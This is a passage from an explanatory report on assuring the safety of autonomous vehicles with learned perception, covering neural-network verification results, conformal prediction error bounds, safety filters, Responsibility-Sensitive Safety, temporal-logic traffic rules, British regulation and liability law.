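| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The largest network was among the easier ones, partly because some of its queries changed only a single pixel. The vision transformers were harder, although they are tiny by current standards. No program proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their values to +1 and −1 to save computing power.

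The 94% figure is also not an estimate for the networks in a car. Volunteers propose the queries and often leave out the easy ones, but nearly a third of the total came from one set about classifying sentences, whose networks had only about 4,000 parameters.

Verification programs can themselves be faulty. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, 77 more than the competition's winner. The queries' designers had removed most images with a counterexample, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof. Elsewhere, ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers, and NeuralSAT gave 94. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave no such answers and solved 3,108 queries, although its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it in two months. The organisers eventually want each program to supply a proof that independent software can check, which would matter a good deal to anyone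 using the result in a safety case.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that one network, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0%, the verifier could also prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. Another network of the same design, trained to tolerate changes of 8 levels, classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

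### Why tolerance to pixel changes is not recognition

A change of 8 brightness levels, about 3% of the full range, covers sensor noise and some deliberate attacks on the image. But when a pedestrian walks from sunlight into shade, the brightness of her coat can drop by half, and if she turns sideways, many pixels switch from coat to background. The new image is far outside the set that the proof covered.

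A network can also easily be stable without recognising anything, for example by outputting "empty road" for every image. Requiring the correct output rules this network out, but correctness can only be checked near images that someone has already labelled. A proof about 10,000 labelled images of pedestrians covers only small changes to those images, so it may not cover a man carrying a mattress.

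Engineers want to prove that the network detects a pedestrian in every picture that contains one. They cannot state that property as a range for each pixel, for the same reason they could not write a specification for the detector. ACAS Xu avoids the problem because its five inputs have physical meanings, so "straight ahead and approaching" is a range of angles and speeds.

Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. The queries about indoor objects cover the pictures a camera would take if it moved, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 17 mph travels in just over a millionth of a second.

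Another set of queries comes closer to what a safety filter needs. It joins two networks, one that generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance and one that estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays near the requested distance as the scene varies. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of 21 queries and refuted it in 12. Such a proof gives an error bound in metres, but it covers only images that the first network can generate. Engineers would still have to show that images of real streets, including those with rain and glare, resemble the generated ones.

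### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, does not depend on a network's internal workings, so it can handle networks of any size. Some verification tools now use it for networks too large for a proof, but Ladner and colleagues note that it offers only probabilistic guarantees.

Suppose engineers measure the true distances to obstacles with separate equipment and choose 99 camera frames at random. For each frame they calculate a score, in this case the number of metres by which the network overestimated the distance. They ignore underestimates, which make the car brake too early but do not cause it to hit the obstacle. They then sort the n scores and, for a desired coverage c, take as their bound the score at position

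k = ⌈(n + 1)c⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and a coverage of 95%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 3 metres, the overestimate in the next frame will be at most 3 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

If the next frame comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original scores. This argument requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or about the network.

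The 95% coverage is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. With only 99 frames, about one sample in 40 would produce a bound with true coverage below 90%. Higher coverage also requires more data. A bound with 99% coverage needs at least 99 frames, and one with 99.9% coverage needs at least 999. With exactly 99 frames, the 99% bound is the largest score in the sample.

### Night rain and changing streets

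An overall coverage of 95% can hide much worse performance in dangerous conditions. Suppose 5% of frames show rain at night and the bound holds for only half of them. If it holds for 97.4% of the other frames, the total is

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 97.4% ≈ 95%

The guarantee still holds, but it is of little use to anyone crossing the road on a wet night. Engineers can calculate a separate bound for night rain. At this frequency, they would need to collect about 2,000 random frames to get 99 suitable ones. They could do the same for unlit roads, dark clothing and people beside parked vans, but combinations of these soon become too rare to sample. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual situation.

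The counting argument also assumes exchangeability, which means that the scores would be just as likely in any other order. Random frames from a fixed set of journeys satisfy this assumption, but 99 consecutive frames from a video do not, because they may show the same pedestrian for a few seconds. As with crash records, a bound may not carry over to a new city or software version. The filter itself can also violate the assumption, because if it slows the car, the camera will record obstacles from different distances than before.

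Error bounds estimated from a sample of ordinary driving do not cover errors that an attacker causes deliberately, because the sample contains no such errors. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and autonomous vehicles, describes attacks that feed false signals to lidar and impair obstacle detection.

Conformal prediction needs true answers to compare predictions with, and in medicine these may be unavailable, as they are for the doses the AI Clinician recommends. Engineers could use the method to bound errors in a forecast of blood pressure, which a nurse can measure later, but that would not bound the error in the recommended treatment.

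### From errors per frame to harm per hour

A camera that takes 10 frames a second takes 36,000 in an hour, and a bound with 95% coverage may fail in 1,800 of them. Most of these failures would be harmless, because no obstacle is near or the next frame corrects the mistake. The number of dangerous failures depends on whether the errors persist. For the same failure rate per frame, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in 10 trillion if the errors were independent, but could be close to one in 20 if low sun affects the whole approach to an obstacle.

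Engineers can partly solve this by calibrating on whole approaches. They would record the largest overestimate during each of 99 separate approaches and use the 95th smallest as the bound. The bound would hold throughout at least 95% of approaches, on average, provided future approaches resemble the sample. This guarantee is more useful than a rate per frame, but one failure in 20 approaches is still far too many for a system that depends on this bound alone.

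Much higher coverage would take an impractical amount of data. At 30 mph, the death rate for American drivers equals one death in about 3 million hours, or 110 billion frames. Only a small share of perception errors would kill anyone, so the permitted error rate is higher than one in 110 billion frames. To work out how much higher, engineers need evidence about how errors persist, how often obstacles appear and what the rest of the car does.

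### What a wider margin costs

Once engineers have a bound, they can require the filter's barrier condition to hold for every state that the measurements allow. For the braking car, the worst state is the shortest possible distance combined with the highest possible speed. If the distance may be overestimated by E metres and the speed underestimated by F metres per second, the filter therefore uses

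d = measured distance − E and v = measured speed + F

In 2020, Sarah Dean and colleagues developed a general version of this idea, called measurement-robust control barrier functions. For the car measured at 20 m/s and 50 metres from an obstacle, error bounds of 3 metres on distance and 1 m/s on speed raise the minimum braking from 1.0 to 3.1 m/s². The guarantee holds as long as both errors stay within their bounds and the filter's model of the brakes is right.

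The next table shows invented distance bounds for three levels of coverage, assuming that speed is measured exactly. The last column gives the highest speed from which the car could stop before hitting an obstacle first measured at 30 metres, if it braked immediately at 6 m/s².

| Coverage | Margin | Minimum braking at 50 metres and 20 m/s | Highest speed for an obstacle at 30 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
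| No margin | 0 metres | 1.0 m/s² | 42 mph |
| 95% | 3 metres | 1.9 m/s² | 40 mph |
| 99% | 8 metres | 3.4 m/s² | 36 mph |
| 99.9% | 20 metres | Full braking, already too late by the filter's calculation | 24 mph |

A fixed margin that covers rare, large errors is therefore often larger than necessary. Engineers can reduce the excess by making the margin depend on the situation. For example, they can bound errors that grow with distance as a percentage of that distance. A 10% bound gives a margin of 5 metres at 50 metres but only 1 metre at 10 metres.

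No margin helps when the detector misses an obstacle completely, because the filter then has no distance to subtract the margin from. Engineers need either a separate bound on missed obstacles or a filter that treats space as occupied until the sensors confirm it is empty.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since every statistical bound depends on future inputs resembling the sample, a car should notice when they do not. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A simple detector checks whether the network's highest class score is unusually low, but networks can be confidently wrong about pictures unlike anything in their training data. Another approach compares the network's internal description of a picture, a list of numbers z, with the descriptions of its training pictures:

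m = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average description, and Σ records how much the numbers usually vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, m, is large when the picture differs from the training pictures in an unusual way. A third method is to train several networks and check whether their outputs disagree.

Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold. If the car raises an alarm whenever m exceeds the 95th smallest of 99 scores from familiar frames, it will raise false alarms on at most 5% of familiar frames on average. At 10 frames a second, that could still mean 1,800 false alarms an hour, so engineers would need a higher threshold or require several alarms in succession. Conformal prediction gives no similar guarantee that the car will recognise unfamiliar frames, because engineers have no representative sample of situations nobody has anticipated.

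Unfamiliar inputs are also not always the ones that cause errors. A bus with a new advertisement may set off an alarm for unfamiliar inputs even though the network detects the bus correctly. A pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk may look so much like the road behind her that the network misses her and the alarm does not go off.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to rely less on a safeguard's learned perception, including diverse components, layers of defence and "micro-ODDs" (very small operational design domains). With micro-ODDs, a car might have one error bound for dry daylight and another for rain at night, and slow to a crawl when neither applies. Engineers could then collect a proper sample for each domain, but the car would need a reliable way to tell which domain it was in.

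### Models with no explicit state

The calculations so far assume that the driving software outputs a distance and a speed. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and speed commands. A vision-language-action model does something similar for a robot and also accepts instructions in words, such as "put the cup on the shelf". Either model may hold information about a pedestrian in its internal numbers without outputting her position.

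Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to a dangerous movement, and that text-based safeguards do not verify whether a movement respects physical limits. They propose checking each planned action against both those limits and the meaning of the instruction. They also suggest using how often a system satisfies its control barrier functions as one measure of its controllability. As the braking example showed, however, a filter can satisfy its condition while using a wrong distance.

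The most direct solution is to give the filter its own detector, as in Synergistic Simplex. Engineers can then use any of the bounds described above, but they have to build, calibrate and maintain a second perception system. They could instead train the driving model to output obstacle detections as well as a path. This takes less work, but the same fault could corrupt both the path and the detections that the filter uses to check it.

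In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy trained a world model, a network that compresses camera pictures into a short list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. They also trained a classifier to recognise failure from those numbers, then computed an approximate safe set in the compressed space. Their filter kept a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, a harm that would be very hard to define in terms of distances and speeds.

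The safe set can be wrong if the world model predicts a harmless outcome for a situation unlike any in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for the model's uncertainty. The filter then steers the robot away from actions whose predicted results are more uncertain than the threshold allows. This worked in experiments with a robot arm on a table, where the robot can usually avoid unfamiliar situations by staying close to movements it was trained on. A car in traffic is less able to avoid them, because other road users can create an unfamiliar situation whatever the car does.

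## Turning traffic law into constraints on a controller

A safety filter relies on assumptions about what other road users will do. Traffic law is a natural source for these assumptions because it sets out how drivers should behave and therefore what they can expect of each other. But the law often uses words such as "careful" and "reasonable", which a controller cannot apply until someone turns them into numbers.

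### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car in the middle lane of a crowded motorway has vehicles on all sides. If one swerves into it, the car may be unable to prevent the crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, therefore sets the more modest aim that a driverless car should never cause a crash.

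Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. Drivers cannot prepare for everything other people might do, so they make reasonable assumptions about the worst they are likely to meet. RSS puts numbers on those assumptions and formalises five common-sense rules: do not run into the vehicle ahead, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid any crash you can without causing another.

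For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rule about the vehicle ahead becomes a minimum gap:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

In the formula, vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_max. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the formula gives a negative value, the minimum gap is zero.

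Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 metres |
| The response time is 1 second | 63 metres |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 24 metres |
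| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 35 metres |
| The front car might stop instantly | 68 metres |

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is large enough again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car keeps to its assumed limit and does not reverse. Each time the gap becomes too small, the response restores the minimum gap or stops the car in time, so the set of collision-free states is invariant in the sense used for safety filters. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a version of the proof, for movement along the lane, constructed with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

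Assigning responsibility also helps avoid conflicting constraints. If a filter has to brake hard for an obstacle but gently for the lorry behind, there may be no action that satisfies both requirements. Under RSS, the lorry driver is responsible for keeping enough distance, so the car brakes for the obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that a car can work out its required response to each neighbour separately and follow the strictest. If they had also required cars to speed up when someone approached too fast from behind, a car between two others might have had to brake and accelerate at once.

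### Why "not to blame" is weaker than "no collision"

If everyone on the road followed RSS and its assumptions held, there would be no collisions. When only one car follows it, RSS guarantees only that this car will not be to blame for a collision, so a lorry may still run into the back of it.

The same is true of a crash ahead. Suppose the front car in the example hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, braking much harder than the assumed 8 m/s². The car behind has left the required 43 metres but now needs 68. In the model's worst case, with brakes that can deliver only 4 m/s², it hits the wreck at about 14 m/s (32 mph). It has still responded properly, so RSS does not make it responsible.

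The duty to avoid other people's crashes narrows this gap. A car that could brake harder than b_min, or steer into an empty lane, would have to do so. But the duty applies only when such a manoeuvre exists, and by the time a crash is imminent, it may be too late for one.

Pedestrians have more to lose from the distinction. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may continue at normal speed, and it is not responsible if she steps out when it is too close to stop and it hits her. On a typical residential street, however, pedestrians have priority and cars must be cautious around them. On some other roads with pavements, a car need not allow for someone suddenly running out. Somebody has to decide which description fits a street beside a school, and that decision will strongly affect how fast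 a car may drive there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not excuse a driver for failing to see a child hidden behind a parked car, because the driver should have been more careful. They also reject assuming that every hidden space contains the worst possible road user, because cars designed that way would drive far too defensively. Designers therefore still have to choose whether a car should pass a parked van at, say, 14 mph or 6 mph. RSS requires them to make a reasonable assumption about the hidden pedestrian, but society has to settle what is reasonable.

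### Choosing the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. The table shows how much they change the required gap. Allowing for the car ahead to stop instantly protects people in more situations, but a car that kept 68 metres clear in city traffic would hold up the vehicles behind and encourage others to cut in.

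*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. For example, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies the formula to German motorways and sets b_min at 6 m/s² so that the minimum gap would roughly match a German rule of thumb, *halber Tacho* ("half the speedometer"). At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 metres, and the formula gives 48 with the paper's other values (a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s²).

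Matching local custom makes a driverless car easier for other drivers to predict, but it also builds in the custom's faults. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the same formula gives a following distance of about 88 metres at 100 km/h if it still allows for a car ahead braking at 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the values may need to change with the weather, so the car also needs information about how slippery the road is.

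### Writing traffic rules in logic

RSS deliberately leaves out most of the highway code. To include more of it, researchers translate individual rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true always, eventually or until something else happens. A computer can then check a planned or recorded journey against the translated rules.

German law requires drivers, as a rule, to keep far enough back to stop if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. One exception is needed at once. When another car cuts in, the driver behind is too close through no fault of his own and needs time to drop back. With an illustrative limit of 3 seconds, the rule becomes

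G[(follows ∧ ¬P[0,3] cut-in) → gap ≥ d]

G means "at every moment" and P[0,3] means "at some moment in the last 3 seconds". The symbols ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "implies". The formula means that whenever a car is following another that has not cut in during the last 3 seconds, the gap must be at least d.

Three seconds is reasonable in the earlier example. If a car cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same speed of 20 m/s, the car behind can restore the required gap in just under two seconds by braking at 2 m/s². The gap has grown only slightly by then, but the required distance has roughly halved because the car behind has slowed down.

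Time limits like this one affect the choice of logic. *TR2MTL* (2024) explains that linear temporal logic can express the order of events but is unsuitable for their duration, whereas metric temporal logic, used above, can express both. It presents a system that uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into logic, a job researchers have mostly done by hand.

Other parts of the rule are harder to translate. The words "as a rule" allow for exceptions that the law does not list. German law also forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. A child in the road is obviously a compelling reason, but a plastic bag that might be an animal is less clear. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) describe traffic rules as fuzzy and not well defined, and propose combining formalisation with a study of the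 law. They wrote rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and tested them on a public dataset of recorded traffic.

Traffic recordings are a useful test of a translated rule because they contain situations that its translators may not have thought of. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* searches drone recordings of German motorways for pairs of cars that came closer than the RSS distance, then selects the cases in which the cars started at a safe distance and a danger arose later. When human drivers come closer than the formula allows, they may be breaking a sensible rule, but the translation may also lack an exception, or the parameters may be stricter than normal practice. A lawyer or traffic engineer has to look at the cases to find out which.

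Rules can also conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running formal models of several rules together to find conflicts before a car encounters them on the road. Even after a calculation finds a conflict, resolving it usually means deciding which rule matters more.

### Keeping a legally safe fallback

A car can also use traffic law to limit which movements by other road users it has to prepare for. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, define legal safety as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Their program checks each planned movement against this standard as the car drives.

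An ordinary planner, which may use machine learning, proposes a path. Like a predictive safety filter, the program approves the path only if it can find a fallback manoeuvre that branches off the path and ends in a safe state. The fallback must avoid every place that other road users could reach without breaking traffic law, allowing for sensor errors.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes 127 test runs with a BMW 7 Series over two days in August 2018. The car drove at up to 15 m/s on a fenced track, with foam dummies as stationary obstacles. All other moving cars and pedestrians were simulated. Some runs used a planner designed to produce random and dangerous paths. One of these paths took the car towards a foam vehicle at about 10 m/s without slowing down. The fallback began after 7 seconds, and the car stopped directly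 in front of the dummy.

The researchers also applied the program to three situations they had recorded in real traffic in the Munich area. In one, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds the program could not rule out a collision, so its fallback was to stop at the junction. Once a cyclist had passed, the program approved the turn. In another, the car changed lanes in dense traffic and never needed its fallback, which suggests that the method need not make a car overly cautious.

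The third recording shows the weakness of assuming that people obey the law. A man looking at his phone walked along the pavement and crossed the road in front of the car. The program normally assumes that pedestrians will not cross in front of passing vehicles, because the rules it uses forbid this. The researchers had removed this assumption in advance, and the car slowed down for him. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to drop a legal assumption. The car's safety around careless pedestrians would then depend on that module, which would probably need machine learning.

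These tests show that the calculations can run on a real car and that the fallback works with a very bad planner. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary streets, because people in a recording cannot react to what the car does differently, and three recorded situations are too few to show how often road users break the assumptions. Pek and colleagues' conclusion that the method could drastically reduce the number of accidents is plausible, but establishing it would take far more driving.

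### Reference drivers

Regulators can avoid listing every rule by comparing an automated car with a model of a good human driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads, forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance uses a "competent and careful" driver to decide what is preventable. When a car in the next lane drifts more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

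Suppose the other car is travelling 20 km/h slower than the automated car when it starts to cut in. The careful driver in the model closes about 10 metres before the two speeds match. If the gap was 12 metres, the collision was preventable and the automated car should have avoided it. With a gap of 8 metres, even the model driver would have crashed. This test is easy to check, but it depends entirely on a few numbers for one kind of manoeuvre.

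Waymo's NIEON model (non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict) represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. The modeled driver's response time depends on how quickly evidence of danger builds up, because people react sooner to a car that brakes hard suddenly than to one that slows gradually. Waymo used the model to compare its car with a human driver in the Santa Monica crash. The model tests reactions after a danger has appeared, so it does not determine how fast a car should approach.

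Koopman and Widen's *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) proposes comparing the car with an attentive, unimpaired driver in each crash it causes. They point out that a fleet with a good average record could still put vulnerable people at greater risk, which a comparison of totals would miss. Their legal standard relies on a court to decide what the reasonable driver would have done.

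### "Careful and competent" in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out a reference driver but does not specify a response time or a braking rate. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A statement of safety principles will guide that decision. The government must frame the principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and road safety improves overall.

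Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, note that this comparison is stricter than one with the average driver, who may be tired or distracted. Waymo's published crash statistics use ordinary human driving as their baseline, so they do not directly show whether its cars meet the British standard.

The standard is not yet in use. The UK government published ten draft principles for comment on 17 June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026). They include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards proactively and behaving predictably. The consultation closed in September, and in October techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that officials were about to analyse the responses and that Parliament would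 have to approve the final statement. The trade body expects a further consultation on the wider regulatory framework around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest date for broader deployment.

Uber and the British company Wayve have offered rides in self-driving taxis in London since 3 September 2026. Each car has a licensed safety driver, and no fully autonomous vehicles are yet available on British roads, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

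The draft principles describe behaviour and set no numerical targets. techUK supports that choice but wants more guidance on what the principles mean in practice. Developers will have to set their own numerical targets and persuade the government that a careful and competent driver would behave the same way.

### Crossing a solid line

Burton and colleagues ask whether a car may cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle. In Britain, the Highway Code deals with this in its rule on double white lines. A driver must not cross the line if the one on his side is solid, except to turn into a side road or premises when it is safe. If necessary, and if the road is clear, he may also cross it to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road-maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. In logic, this is roughly

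G[crosses → (safe ∧ turning off) ∨ (necessary ∧ clear ∧ (stationary vehicle ∨ listed slow vehicle))]

where ∨ means "or" and a horse counts as a listed slow vehicle. The formula gives definite answers to some questions. A car may pass a cyclist doing 8 mph but must stay behind one doing 12. It must also stay behind a tractor doing 8 mph, because tractors are not on the list.

The controller has to calculate whether the road is "clear". Suppose a van has broken down, and the car needs 6 seconds to pass it at 5 m/s, covering 30 metres on the wrong side of the road. An oncoming car travelling at a 40 mph limit covers 107 metres in that time, so the road must be clear for at least 137 metres. If the oncoming car is doing 50 mph, the distance is about 164 metres. A program designed for drivers who obey the limit would allow the car to pass with 150 metres clear, and the two cars could then collide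 if neither slowed down. Highway authorities tend to use solid lines where drivers cannot see far ahead, so the car may not be able to confirm that even 137 metres are clear.

The car also needs a fallback throughout the manoeuvre. Stopping beside the van would leave the car facing oncoming traffic, so it must be able either to finish passing or to drop back behind the van. Pek's program applies the same idea at junctions, where a fallback must end before or after the crossing area.

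"Necessary" is harder to define. Passing a van that has broken down may be necessary, but passing one that is waiting at a red light is not. An engineer might use metric temporal logic to allow passing only after the van has been still for 30 seconds, but some red lights last longer. The engineer would then have to include the state of the traffic lights, the van's hazard lights and perhaps whether anyone is sitting in the van.

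The Highway Code's list of exceptions does not include a fallen branch, so a car that follows the list will wait until somebody moves the branch. The regulations behind the Code have further exceptions, including one for circumstances outside the driver's control, and a lawyer could argue that a branch qualifies. A careful and competent driver would probably look for oncoming traffic and go round. The 2024 Act leaves some room for this, because it counts a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. But the Act does not specify which offences are acceptable, and the first draft principle requires vehicles to obey traffic law and the Highway Code.

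### Can anyone list reasonable behaviour in advance?

The branch illustrates a general objection to these methods, which follows from the semantic gap that Burton and colleagues describe. Nobody can specify careful city driving completely, and the standard of "reasonable care" allows for this by leaving the details open until a case arises. Every list of exceptions settles some of those details too early, and a manufacturer that has followed the list may see no reason to do more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the norms behind the duty of care are fluid and that courts clarify them gradually.

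Courts usually clarify traffic norms after someone has been hurt, but a car's controller has to set its speed beforehand. Software that drives a car past a parked van always contains some assumption about a hidden pedestrian, even if the assumption is implicit in a network's weights. A published rule makes the assumption visible, so parents near a school can object to a passing speed of 17 mph before any child has run into the road, and engineers can calculate how much 10 mph would add to journey time.

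In the British consultation, Clinch and Chamberlayne's firm objected that a duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users sounded weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver, and proposed stronger wording before the principles took effect. The draft contains no following distances or passing speeds, so respondents could dispute only its wording and could not say whether a particular distance or speed was too risky.

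The reply is therefore strongest for quantities that matter on every journey, such as following distances and speeds past parked vehicles. A regulator can publish these as minimum requirements and revise them as evidence comes in. The reply is much weaker for the branch in the road and for situations nobody has thought to write down. If published numbers are only a minimum, a car that meets them can still be driving carelessly, and someone will have to judge that from the facts of the case.

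## How liability law judges an AI system

Liability law determines who must compensate an injured person, and the prospect of paying gives firms a financial reason to prevent injuries. When an automated car hits a pedestrian, a court may have to decide whether 17 mph was too fast for passing parked vans on that street, even if no regulator has published a limit for doing so.

The injured person, or claimant, usually has to show that her case is more likely true than not. What she has to show depends on the kind of claim.

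| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person or firm failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Finding the careless decision among years of data collection and training |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | Software is not an employee and cannot commit a wrong |
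| Defective product | The product was less safe than the law requires, and this caused the injury | Showing what the product should have done, or that a safer design was possible |
| Strict liability without a defect | The car's operation caused the injury | Hardly any, but most legal systems reserve this rule for special activities such as blasting |

### Negligence without a driver

A negligence claim has four parts: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Road users plainly owe each other a duty of care, and medical records usually prove the damage, so most disputes concern breach and causation. A video of the crash may settle both in a claim against a human driver.

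If software was driving, the pedestrian must find a person or firm that was careless. She might argue that the developers released a detector without testing it properly on people partly hidden by parked vehicles. To prove this, she needs their test records and an expert to interpret them. She must then show that better work would have prevented the injury. Engineers can replay the car's camera recordings and confirm that the detector's neural network missed her. But the expert would have to retrain the network to show that more training pictures would have helped. The new network would differ from the old one in millions of weights, and the developers could dispute whether the added pictures had caused any improvement.

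The claim is much easier to make if somebody wrote down the careless decision. A court can examine a setting that lets the car pass parked vans at 17 mph as easily as it can examine a driver's choice of speed.

Vicarious liability lets the pedestrian sue the firm for an engineer's carelessness, but she still has to prove that the engineer was careless. A hospital doctor who reasonably relied on the AI Clinician has committed no wrong, so the hospital is not vicariously liable. The patient could argue instead that the hospital itself was careless in buying or maintaining the software, but she would then need the same kind of evidence as the pedestrian.

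### The Hand formula

Courts need some way to decide which precautions a reasonable firm would take. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board, the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. A firm that leaves the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of that loss.

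Suppose an extra sensor costs $2,000 over the life of a car and might prevent a fatal crash. Let the loss be $13 million, close to the value the US Department of Transportation has placed on preventing one death. If the sensor lowers the chance of the crash by 1 in 10,000, its expected benefit is $1,300, less than its cost, so the formula does not require the firm to fit it. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 5,000, the expected benefit is $2,600 and the firm should fit it.

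In a fleet of 10,000 cars, one of those assumptions implies one death prevented and the other implies two. Developers are unlikely to have test results precise enough to show which is correct, so each side's experts in a lawsuit could honestly reach opposite conclusions.

The answer can be clearer for a change in behaviour. Slowing from 17 to 10 mph for 40 metres adds almost four seconds, which costs about 2 cents if a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. By Hand's formula, the car should slow down if this lowers the chance of a death by more than about 1 in 640 million, which is roughly six times the average risk of a death on 40 metres of American road. Under the formula, cars would therefore not have to slow down this much everywhere, but they could easily have to beside a school when children are going home. The cost would be higher if other cars were held up behind, and the benefit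 would be higher if injuries were counted as well as deaths.

Judges seldom ask juries to do such sums. Most juries hear only that they should consider what a reasonable person would have done.

### Firms that cannot pay

Hand's formula gives a firm the right incentive only if the firm can pay for the harm it causes. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses what happens when it can't. A start-up with assets of $2 million, for example, can lose no more than that, however large the court's award, so a precaution that cuts the chance of a crash by 1 in 5,000 saves it only $400. The start-up has no financial reason to spend $2,000 on that precaution, although the total expected benefit is $2,600. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had assets of at least $10 million.

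Insurance can restore the incentive if the insurer covers the full loss and can check what the firm has done.

| The firm's position | What the $2,000 precaution saves the firm | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay the full $13 million | $2,600 | Yes |
| It can pay only $2 million and has no insurance | $400 | No |
| It has full insurance, and the insurer checks for the precaution | $2,600 off the premium | Yes |
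| It has full insurance, and the insurer cannot check | Nothing | No |

The start-up has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. If the chance of the crash is 3 in 10,000 without the precaution, a fair premium is $3,900, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $600. Shavell's analysis therefore supports making insurance compulsory. The required cover must also be large enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the firm. If the law requires only $5 million of cover, the precaution saves the firm $1,000 in premiums and $400 of its own expected loss, which together are less than the precaution costs.

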